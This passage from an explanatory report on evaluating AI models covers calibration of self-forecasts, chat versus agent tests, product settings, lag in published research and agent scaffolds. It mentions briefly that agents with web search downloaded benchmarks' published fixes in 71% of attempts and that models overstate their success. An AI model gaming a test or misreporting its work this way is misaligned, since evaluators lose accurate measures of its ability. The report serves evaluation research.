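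The first two experiments turned off hidden reasoning to stop the models from solving the tasks before forecasting, so they do not show how well a model forecasts when it can think first. All three experiments were about programming, and no human programmers made forecasts for the same tasks. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced.

Kaddour and colleagues tested slightly newer models on harder tasks in February 2026. They had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run or change it, and again after the attempt, when it reviewed the proposed fix. In a variant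 of the review, the researchers told the second agent to find problems before asking it for a probability.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the attempt | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after an ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after a search for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
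| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Before the attempt, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself a 99% chance of success on average, which left almost no room to rank the tasks. For all three models, the forecast made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than the one made when the model could see its finished fix. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

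Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking fix draws attention away from how hard the task was. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success and listed the main risk as the difficulty of finding the setting's exact name without outside documentation. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the proposed code, but the fix failed.

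The researchers also asked for forecasts when the working agent was a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Confidence fell during the work, whereas it rose in the study by Barkan and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% to 17%, below its real success rate of 27%. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. The two studies used different models and tasks. In one, the working agent judged its own progress, while in the other, a second agent judged it and was instructed to look for signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain the opposite trends. In both studies, the average forecast changed considerably during the work but did not become a reliable guide to which tasks would fail.

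Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked newer models to predict running time rather than success. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly expected tasks to take longer than they did. The size of the error differs between models, so a correction that suits one may not suit another. On the program-rebuilding tasks, dividing GPT-5.5's average forecast by four would have brought it close to the actual average, but the same correction would have cut Opus 4.8's average forecast from 99 minutes to about 25, when its runs took 85 minutes on average.

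### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too, so a model's errors are easier to interpret alongside human results. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots and people the same tasks in five studies. The tasks were predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, guessing what sketches showed, and answering two sets of trivia questions. In the last three studies, participants first did a short practice round with feedback. They then forecast how many items they would get right, did the main round without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right.

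| | Correct | Forecast before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (out of 20)** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **First trivia set (out of 22)** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
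| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

ChatGPT-4 and the people had nearly the same scores and nearly the same forecasts on the sketches. After the task, the people's estimates moved slightly closer to their actual scores, while ChatGPT-4's rose by almost three sketches, away from its actual score. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 and then estimated that it had recognised 14.

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's news article on the research for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the humans could adjust their expectations afterwards. That fits the results for the sketches but not for the first trivia set, where both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the round and the people's did not. The people became so pessimistic that they expected to have done worse than chance on two-choice questions.

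Participants also stated their confidence right after each answer, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate AUROCs. On the sketches, people and chatbots ranked their guesses about equally well, with values between 0.74 and 0.79. On the first trivia set, people's confidence was no better than chance (0.50), while the best chatbot, Claude Sonnet 3.5, reached 0.65. These values describe confidence in answers already given, so they are not directly comparable with those for forecasts made before a task. They also come from short questions. These studies did not measure whether an experienced programmer would forecast their own success at repairing software better than an agent forecasts its own.

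### Models that contradict their own limits

A tester can also measure self-knowledge without an answer key, by letting the model decide where its limits lie and then checking whether it sticks to them. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had each of five models write 450 tasks it considered feasible for itself and 450 it considered infeasible, for reasons such as missing context, excessive computation or harmful intent. They then gave 800 of these tasks back to the same model, which could answer each one or declare it infeasible and say why.

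A model's two judgements agreed on at most 80% of the tasks. (The paper's abstract reverses this figure, stating that models are unsure of their abilities more than 80% of the time.) On tasks that tested the limits of skill and computation, models mostly overestimated their abilities, declining tasks they had earlier written as feasible. On tasks with missing context, most models did the reverse, answering questions they had designed to be unanswerable.

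Kale's *Mirage of Mastery* made the test harder by altering the problems. Four models wrote problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving, and confirmed their confidence in a second check. Software then replaced technical terms with others from the same field, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changed the numbers by about 15%. Experts removed altered problems that had become harder or no longer made sense. The models still said they could not solve many of the rest: 79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 58% for Mistral Large and 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

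Kale concludes that the models were confident because they had memorised problems and solutions. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Some of the reversals would probably have happened even on unaltered tasks, since the earlier study found contradictions there too. Translating the instructions might also have made a model less confident, whether or not it had memorised the original.

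Both studies measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that always claimed it could do a task and always produced a wrong answer would count as perfectly consistent. Some of the refusals also reflected ethical rules rather than a lack of skill. The studies do show that a model's answer to "can you do this?" is unstable, so a tester should ask about the same task in several wordings before giving the answer any weight.

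### Improving the forecasts

The simplest remedy is the subtraction from the worked example. Suppose the agent in the invented bug suite forecasts an 80% success rate on 20 practice bugs and fixes 11 of them, or 55%. The evaluator would subtract 25 percentage points from its later forecasts. With so few bugs, the success rate has a standard error of about 11 points, so the right correction could easily be 15 or 35. With 100 practice bugs, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

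Subtracting the same amount from every forecast can push low forecasts below zero. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting an S-shaped curve to earlier forecasts and their results, then using the curve to convert each stated forecast into a success rate. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews and measured the result by expected calibration error, which groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between forecast and success rate across the groups. The error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But a model that solves 35% of its tasks can get close to zero error by forecasting 35% every time. The correction fixed the overall level of the forecasts but didn't improve how well they ranked tasks by likelihood of success, which remained weak (an AUROC of 0.58).

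Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence in all three models, by 13 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts on good and bad fixes alike, so simply lowering all the forecasts would have worked as well. For the other two, forecasts fell more on failed fixes than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, although these differences were not statistically significant. One failed fix was a one-line addition to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its results. Looking for bugs raised the cost per task from 23 to 52 cents.

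Records of earlier work can improve the ranking itself. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that judges a finished run using stored results from past tasks instead of asking the model how confident it is. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.72, and the method reached 0.86. Failed runs on AppWorld often look clean, so an agent reviewing its own run has little evidence to judge it by. Results from earlier tasks add information that the run does not contain.

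A developer can also train a model to forecast. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for its chance of success at every step of a task and rewarded it according to the final outcome:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated probability, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. For a model with a 30% chance of success, the average reward is 0.79 if its stated probability is 30% and 0.43 if it is 90%. Honest forecasts therefore get the highest average reward, unlike in training where a grader rewards any report that sounds successful.

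On recorded runs in three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain had little to do with self-knowledge, because long runs tend to fail. A formula using only the number of steps and the length of the output outperformed the trained model in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained model's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with near-chance values before training. In further training on live tasks, the model mainly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. The model is also small and could barely predict its own success before training, so a leading model might gain less.

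### Using a forecast

Forecasts are most useful for deciding which tasks to try first and which results to check most carefully, because both depend mainly on ranking. The benefit is modest at the AUROC values Kaddour and colleagues measured. At an AUROC of 0.62, if each solved task is paired with each failed one, the failed task has the higher forecast in about 38% of pairs, counting ties as half.

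Whether to attempt a task at all depends on the level as well, and on the stakes. An attempt is worthwhile on average if

p > loss / (gain + loss)

If success earns one dollar and failure loses four, the task is worth taking only when the chance of success is above 0.8. An uncorrected forecast of 0.9 is above that threshold. Subtracting 25 percentage points lowers it to 0.65, so the manager should decline the task or give it to someone else.

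Forecasts are a poor basis for accepting finished work. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a rule that accepted every fix rated at least 70% would have let through 72% of the faulty fixes if the ratings came from an ordinary review, and 45% if they came from a search for bugs. Asking other models for a second opinion would not have solved the problem either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

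A forecast also cannot replace a test of what the model can do, because the correction comes from test results. The correction applies only to the model, scaffold and kind of task that produced those results. Suppose the tester in the bug suite raised the agent's token budget and it fixed 65 bugs instead of 55, while its forecast stayed at 80. The right deduction would then be 15, and subtracting the old 25 would give an estimate 10 too low.

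## What a test in the chat window leaves out

In the invented bug suite, the model fixed 20 bugs in a chat-mode test and 55 as an agent. The bug that makes the calendar program skip the last day of each month could be one that the model fixed only as an agent.

### One bug in a chat window

Suppose the calendar's month view gets its list of days from a shared routine in a second file, and this routine stops one day early. The reminder feature uses the same routine, but a programmer added the missing day there by hand. A complete fix has to correct the routine and remove the added day from the reminders.

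The tester pastes the bug report and the month-view file into a chat window. The model cannot open the second file, so it cannot see what the routine does. It may guess and patch the month view, which leaves the routine wrong for the rest of the program, or it may ask to see the file. A careful programmer would ask too, but asking counts as a failure in a test that allows only one answer. The signs of the missing file in the transcript are a request for more code, a phrase such as "assuming your routine returns", or a call to a function that does not exist in the project.

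If the tester also pastes the second file, the model can find the loop that stops early and correct it. But it cannot run the program, so it can only check the correction by rereading the code. The transcript will then contain an untested claim such as "the calendar now shows every day".

The corrected routine returns all 31 days of January, the reminder code adds its extra day, and the program crashes on 32 January. An agent would see an error message that names the reminder file and could then fix that file too. In the chat test, the message appears only in the tester's log, after the model has answered. An error from a file the model never received is good evidence that the set-up contributed to the failure.

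Keeping track of changes is also harder in chat. If twelve parts of the program use the routine, an agent can list them in a file and tick them off as it works. A model in a chat-mode test has only its reply and any hidden reasoning to work in, so it may list all twelve parts but change only nine of them.

Finally, the model may diagnose the bug correctly but misspell a variable name in the fix. An agent would find the mistake the first time it ran the tests, but a model with only one attempt fails. Evaluators can recognize this kind of failure when a sound explanation is followed by code that fails for a trivial reason. The same prompt may well produce a working fix on another run.

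All of these failures get the same mark as an answer from a model that does not understand loops. To tell them apart, the tester can supply what was missing and ask again. If the model fixes the bug after seeing the second file or the error message, it had the necessary skill, and the tester has done by hand part of what a scaffold would do. Many chat products offer file uploads and other tools, so a test in a chat window is not always strictly a chat-mode test. The tester should check the transcript for tool calls before calling it one.

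### What the product adds

The chat product can lower the score further. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default in ChatGPT for free and Go accounts. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reported that Luna is the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Plus and Pro subscribers could use another model in the family, Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) adds that OpenAI had tuned a version of Sol only for ChatGPT's chat mode. Two people who tested "ChatGPT" that month may therefore have tested different models. Even a tester who chose Sol may not have tested the version available through the API, which lets software send requests to a model directly.

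The model can also change during a test. According to OpenAI's help page on GPT-5.5 as of June 2026, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before their chats switched to a "mini" version. A tester who sent two messages for each of the 100 bugs within three hours would have got the last 40 replies from the smaller model. In March, OpenAI had used GPT-5.4 mini in the same way for paying users, who could not select it themselves. A transcript copied from the window may not show which model wrote each reply. A drop in the success rate partway through a session may mean the model has switched, and putting the bugs in random order can make such a drop easier to spot.

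Reasoning may be off or set low. The August update gave free users a "Think" button for harder questions, so those who did not press it were testing the model with less reasoning. Chat products usually display a thinking time or a summary of the reasoning above the answer, so if a transcript has neither, the model probably answered directly.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how one such setting affected a coding agent. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had found only slightly worse results at medium effort. Users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company restored the higher default on 7 April.

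Two other changes affected Claude Code in the same weeks. Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw repetition, forgetfulness and odd choices of tools. Then, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Users would not normally see such an instruction in the transcript, only a series of replies of about the same length, whatever the task.

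None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API. A tester who suspects the product can therefore send the same bugs through the API, with the model and reasoning effort set explicitly, and compare the scores. But API access has faults too. The research organisation Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting companies and found that some answers broke off early because the host allowed less text than it advertised. The service that passed requests to one host did not pass on the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. If a reply stops mid-sentence, or scores are identical at low and high effort, the tester should check the connection before drawing conclusions about the model.

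A filter may also block a request or pass it to another model. Anthropic intends users to see when this happens in ordinary use of Claude Fable 5, but testers working through the API may have to look for it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in one test of long agent tasks, the switch to Claude Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry and not in the response. A tester who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

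### The lag in published research

Researchers who publish tests of language models also choose a model and settings, and their readers often cannot tell what they chose. To measure how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that reported a numerical result for a named model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law, education or programming.

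For each paper, they calculated how far the tested model was behind the best one available:

gap = index score of the best public model at the time of the test − index score of the best model in the paper

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now fits to results on 59 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using the same theory of human testing as the earlier formula for ability. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale.

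The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But only 18.4% of the full texts they checked stated when the tests took place. For all other papers, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When a paper named "ChatGPT" without a version, they counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The result depends heavily on both assumptions.

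| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a date and have a scored model | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model in ChatGPT at the time | 2.21 |
| Without papers that mention an unversioned "ChatGPT" | 7.49 |

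The figure of 3.52 is the most reliable for the papers it covers because it requires no guess about dates, but those papers are not typical. Medical papers, for example, state a date far more often than programming papers. The main estimate is probably too high because of which model it assumes "ChatGPT" means. In 189 papers whose abstract said only "ChatGPT", the full text named the OpenAI model. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and had made no difference in the other 70. The opposite assumption gives 2.21, which is probably too low, since many researchers used older models when better ones were available. In every version of the estimate, the typical study used a model behind the best of its time, but the gap could be anywhere from a small step to more than a full generation.

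The gap also reflects only the choice of model. The index uses the best score a model has reached on each benchmark in any setting, so a study that tested the leading model without tools or reasoning would have a gap of zero. Those settings also vary, since the results Epoch collects from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds for different models, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

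Gringras and Salahshoor checked which settings were disclosed in the papers, and could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Of 524 that tested a model capable of reasoning, 111 (21.2%) stated whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools mentioned tool use. Researchers who didn't mention reasoning or tools may still have used them, so these figures measure how often papers reported their settings, not how often researchers tested models poorly.

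On the main estimate, the gap grew by 4.07 points per year, about a third as fast as the best models improved. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found a similar trend in medicine using a simpler measure, the average time from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication. That time rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

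Randomised trials, which usually carry the most weight in medicine, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial was 21 months behind, and half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version. Trials were further behind because 62% of them tested a family whose developer had stopped updating it, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found little support for slow research as the explanation, since trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study. But only 22 trials tested such a family, so the study cannot rule out some effect of slow publication.

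### Conclusions about "AI"

An old model in the methods section does less harm if the abstract names it. Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a category comes from correcting the labels that their language model assigned. It gave this label to about 42% of abstracts. On a sample that two people had also labelled, it found about 75% of the general claims and wrongly applied the label to about 5% of the other abstracts. A simplified version of the correction is

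true share = (0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 0.53

The numerator removes the false alarms that would occur if no abstract made a general claim, and the denominator is the increase in the label's probability when an abstract does make one. The result also depends on which human coder's labels are used as the standard. It would be 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's. The share is about half on any of these figures.

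Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A weakness found in an old model may persist in the newest. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind the best available, as one might expect if outdated models were causing those conclusions. The models in those papers were 0.29 points closer to the best, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The audit is a reason to check which model a study tested, but not to assume that its finding is wrong.

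### The 12% illustration

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several shortfalls might combine. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning, a weaker scaffold and no tools. Each downgrade leaves a fraction g of the previous score:

share retained = g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉ ≈ 0.12

The final score is 9.9%. Even small losses compound quickly. Nine factors of 0.95 leave 63% of the original score, and nine factors of 0.90 leave 39%.

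The individual factors are uncertain, however. Four of them also involve a change of model:

| Label | Share retained | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4 |
| Model tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |

These four factors alone reduce the score to 29% of its starting value. Some of that loss comes from using an older or weaker model, but the comparisons cannot show how much. The factor for tools comes from comparing two companies' models in the same scaffold, not from taking tools away from one model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the remaining five factors from the closest published comparisons.

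Multiplying the factors also assumes that each downgrade removes the same fraction of the score whatever else has changed. Suppose that in the bug suite, the agent's whole advantage over the chat test comes from running the tests and then correcting its fix. Removing either step cuts the number of bugs it fixes from 55 to 20, because each step is useless without the other. Removing both also leaves 20, but multiplication would count the same loss twice and predict 55 × (20/55)², or about 7 bugs.

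The error can also go the other way. If an agent can find a fact either by searching the web or by reading a manual, losing one source may not affect its performance, while losing both may make the task impossible. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the factors interact, and they chose the final score to represent a poor set-up instead of measuring how a model performs in one. The figure of 12% shows that neglected settings could together matter a great deal, but it does not estimate how much of the best models' ability published studies capture.

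### When a chat test is enough

A chat test is the right test when people will use the model in the same way. A clinic whose staff ask a free chatbot about drug interactions needs to know how often that chatbot is wrong with its default model and settings, not how well the company's best model would do as an agent. OpenAI ran this kind of test on Luna. According to Help Net Security, the company found that Luna's answers to financial, medical and legal questions contained a factual error about 62% less often than those from the previous default. A result like this holds only until the company changes the default again, so the clinic should record the date and repeat the test after an update.

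Chat tests also suit tasks that consist of recalling facts, giving advice or reasoning about information in the prompt. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, requires no files or code. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on it at high reasoning effort, using several prompts and randomness settings, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain the whole range. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

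Even a simple question-and-answer test needs a working set-up. The larger version of gpt-oss sometimes needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer a GPQA question, and some hosts cut it off before that. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that another open model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others in Epoch's experiment. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of the difference came from replies that never arrived. A chat test is therefore enough for such questions only if the model can finish its reasoning and its answers.

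### When a chat score is too high

A chat test can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the calendar example, the tester chose which files to paste. If the tester pasted only the faulty routine, they had already located the bug, which may be the hardest part of the job. A correct answer then shows that the model can repair the loop, but doesn't show whether it could have found the loop among thousands of files.

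The model may also have seen the questions in training. If a test and its answers were online when the developer collected the training text, the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Testing a model can also give its developer the questions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit of 255 studies that used ChatGPT, in which Balloccu and colleagues found that researchers had exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in about a year. A company that trains on its users' conversations could then train its next model on those samples.

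Agents can also find answers left in the test files. The Decoder reports that the programming model IQuest-Coder scored better than much larger models on SWE-bench because the test files apparently included each project's later history, where the model could read the finished repairs. In a chat-mode test, the model could not have opened that history.

Real work can also require many steps in a row, while a chat question often tests only one. Suppose a model gets a typical step right 95% of the time. If a job takes 20 steps, one uncorrected error ruins it and errors are independent, the chance of success is

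0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If two agents each get 95% of steps right on the first try, both would score 95% on a chat test of single steps. But if one of them also notices and repairs four out of five of its errors, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and its chance of completing a 20-step job is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The other agent's chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A tester has to let an agent attempt the whole job to find out how often it catches its own mistakes.

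## Adding tools and an agent scaffold

In the invented bug suite, the model fixed 20 bugs in a chat-mode test and 55 as an agent. The trained network was the same both times, so the 35 additional fixes depended on the scaffold. To get a similar gain on other tasks, a tester needs to know what each part of a scaffold contributes and how much the score would change with a different scaffold.

### What a scaffold controls

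*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures. C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees. U carries out the model's actions and records the results. T decides when the run ends. In simplified notation, one step is

cₜ = C(sₜ), aₜ ~ model(cₜ), sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ)

and the steps repeat until T(sₜ) = 1. Here s is the state of the task together with the record of the run, c is the text shown to the model, and a is the model's output. In the calendar example, C puts the bug report and the latest error message into the prompt, U runs the tests, and T ends the run when the model writes a final message or uses up its budget.

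Scaffolds vary widely in size. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven agent programs and found the same seven parts in all of them: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and ways to add extensions. The smallest program, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, the command line, while Claude Code has 43 tools. mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times its size, although the scores come from different models and dates.

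### What each component adds

| Component | What it gives the model | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | The result of running a program | An error message that names the reminder file |
| Search | Files or web pages that were not in the prompt | The twelve places that use the faulty routine |
| Files and memory | A record outside the context window | A list of the places still to change |
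| Context management | Room for more steps | Old test logs cut to a few lines |
| Planning | An explicit order of work | Fix the routine, then the reminders, then run every test |
| Review by a second call | Another look at the result with a fresh prompt | A question about whether the reminders still work |

A model with web search can look up the answers to a public benchmark. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers cut off web access and started again.

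A second call to the same model can catch errors that the first missed, but it can't replace running the tests. Kaddour and colleagues found that models used this way as reviewers rated many faulty fixes as likely to work.

Some useful parts of a scaffold are very small. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the records of an agent's runs and rewrites the scaffold to prevent the failures it finds. On SWE-bench, agents often committed their changes (saved them to the project's version history) before submitting, which caused the grading program to receive an empty fix. Checking for this just before submission could raise the pass rate by more than 2%. In data analysis, agents often evaluated a statistical model on the same data they had used to fit it. The language model could hold some data back for evaluation, but did not do so reliably unless the scaffold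 included an instruction to do so.

But better instructions alone may not be enough. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a scaffold that at first offered only the command line. The final version solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code that runs between steps, while the new system prompt did not help by itself.

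### Context management in a small window

When an agent's history no longer fits in the context window, a simple scaffold has to stop, even if the agent is halfway through a repair.

To measure how much this lowers success rates, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold whose parts they could switch on and off separately. They ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Without context management, a run ended with an error once its history overflowed the context window. With context management, the scaffold replaced old tool output with a short marker, asked the model to summarise older steps, or did both. The table shows how many percentage points context management added to the success rate, averaged over the four models.

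| Context window | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The gain shrinks because fewer runs overflow a larger window. On SWE-bench Verified, 78.7% of the unmanaged runs overflowed at 32,000 tokens and 8.7% at 128,000. In the smallest window, most unmanaged runs ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code.

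An overflow can reverse the ranking of two models. At 32,000 tokens without management, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the much smaller Nemotron-3 30B solved 9.4%. With any of the management methods, the larger model solved at least 51% and the smaller one at most 24%.

Whether a scaffold was managed mattered more than which method it used. The managed scaffolds had similar success rates, and the cheapest one shortened old output first, then asked for a summary only if that was not enough. Fan and colleagues also gave some agents a tool for recovering the deleted text. The tool did not improve accuracy, and in more than half of the settings that offered it, no agent used it.

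Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar effect with another scaffold. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, a small Qwen model solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks when the scaffold kept the full history and 72 when it shortened older tool output. The second version also told the agent to try something else when it kept repeating a failing command, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. The gap was close to zero with a window of 262,144 tokens.

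### Planning and specialised tools

Planning and extra tools help some models and not others. Fan and colleagues tested both with the 128,000-token window. In the planning version, the model wrote a list of steps before starting and updated the list as it worked. To test the tools, they compared a full set, which had separate commands for reading, editing and searching files, to the command line alone. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

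| Model | Planning and full tools | No planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Planning clearly improved only the smallest model's score. Without a plan, 68.6% of that model's runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 27.8% with a plan. For the 550B model and Mistral, planning mainly cut the cost per task, by about 30%, largely by removing repeated checks after an edit. Their scores were slightly lower with a plan.

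The smallest model had a different problem with the command line. It kept calling tools that it had learned to use in training but that the scaffold did not offer. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line-only runs ended after such calls. A tester who saw only the score could mistake this for a lack of programming skill, but the log would show the calls to missing tools. The 550B model did better with the command line alone, because it could combine several operations in one command.

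Without the full tools, Mistral's score fell by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but rose by almost 7 on Terminal-Bench, where it already worked mostly through the command line. Some models can also work around a missing tool. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. In both tests, the number of problems Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45 hard ones from SWE-bench, changed by at most one.

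### Three scaffold designs

The components can form very different scaffolds. For example, an agent might be asked how many of the museums in an attached spreadsheet opened before the city's first railway station. It would have to read the file, look up the station's opening date on the web and count the museums that opened earlier.

ReAct, short for "reason and act", is the standard agent loop, in which the model reasons about the next step before each tool call. It might open the spreadsheet, search for the station, find that two sources disagree, search again, and then count the museums. The model chooses each step as it goes, so it can change its plan after every result. It also has to keep track of the whole task while dealing with each detail.

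A planner-actor-rater scaffold splits the work into three roles, all played by the same model with different instructions. The planner writes a short list of next steps and cannot use tools. The actor carries out the steps and submits an answer. The rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. If the actor used the date the city approved the railway instead of the date the station opened, the rater could send the answer back, and the planner would add another search.

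In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a complete plan without tools. A fresh prompt then passes the plan to an executor, which is the same model with tools. Nobody revises the plan, so if it assumes that a spreadsheet lists museums' opening dates and the spreadsheet turns out to list their addresses but not the dates, the executor has to manage with the plan as written.

### The GAIA experiment

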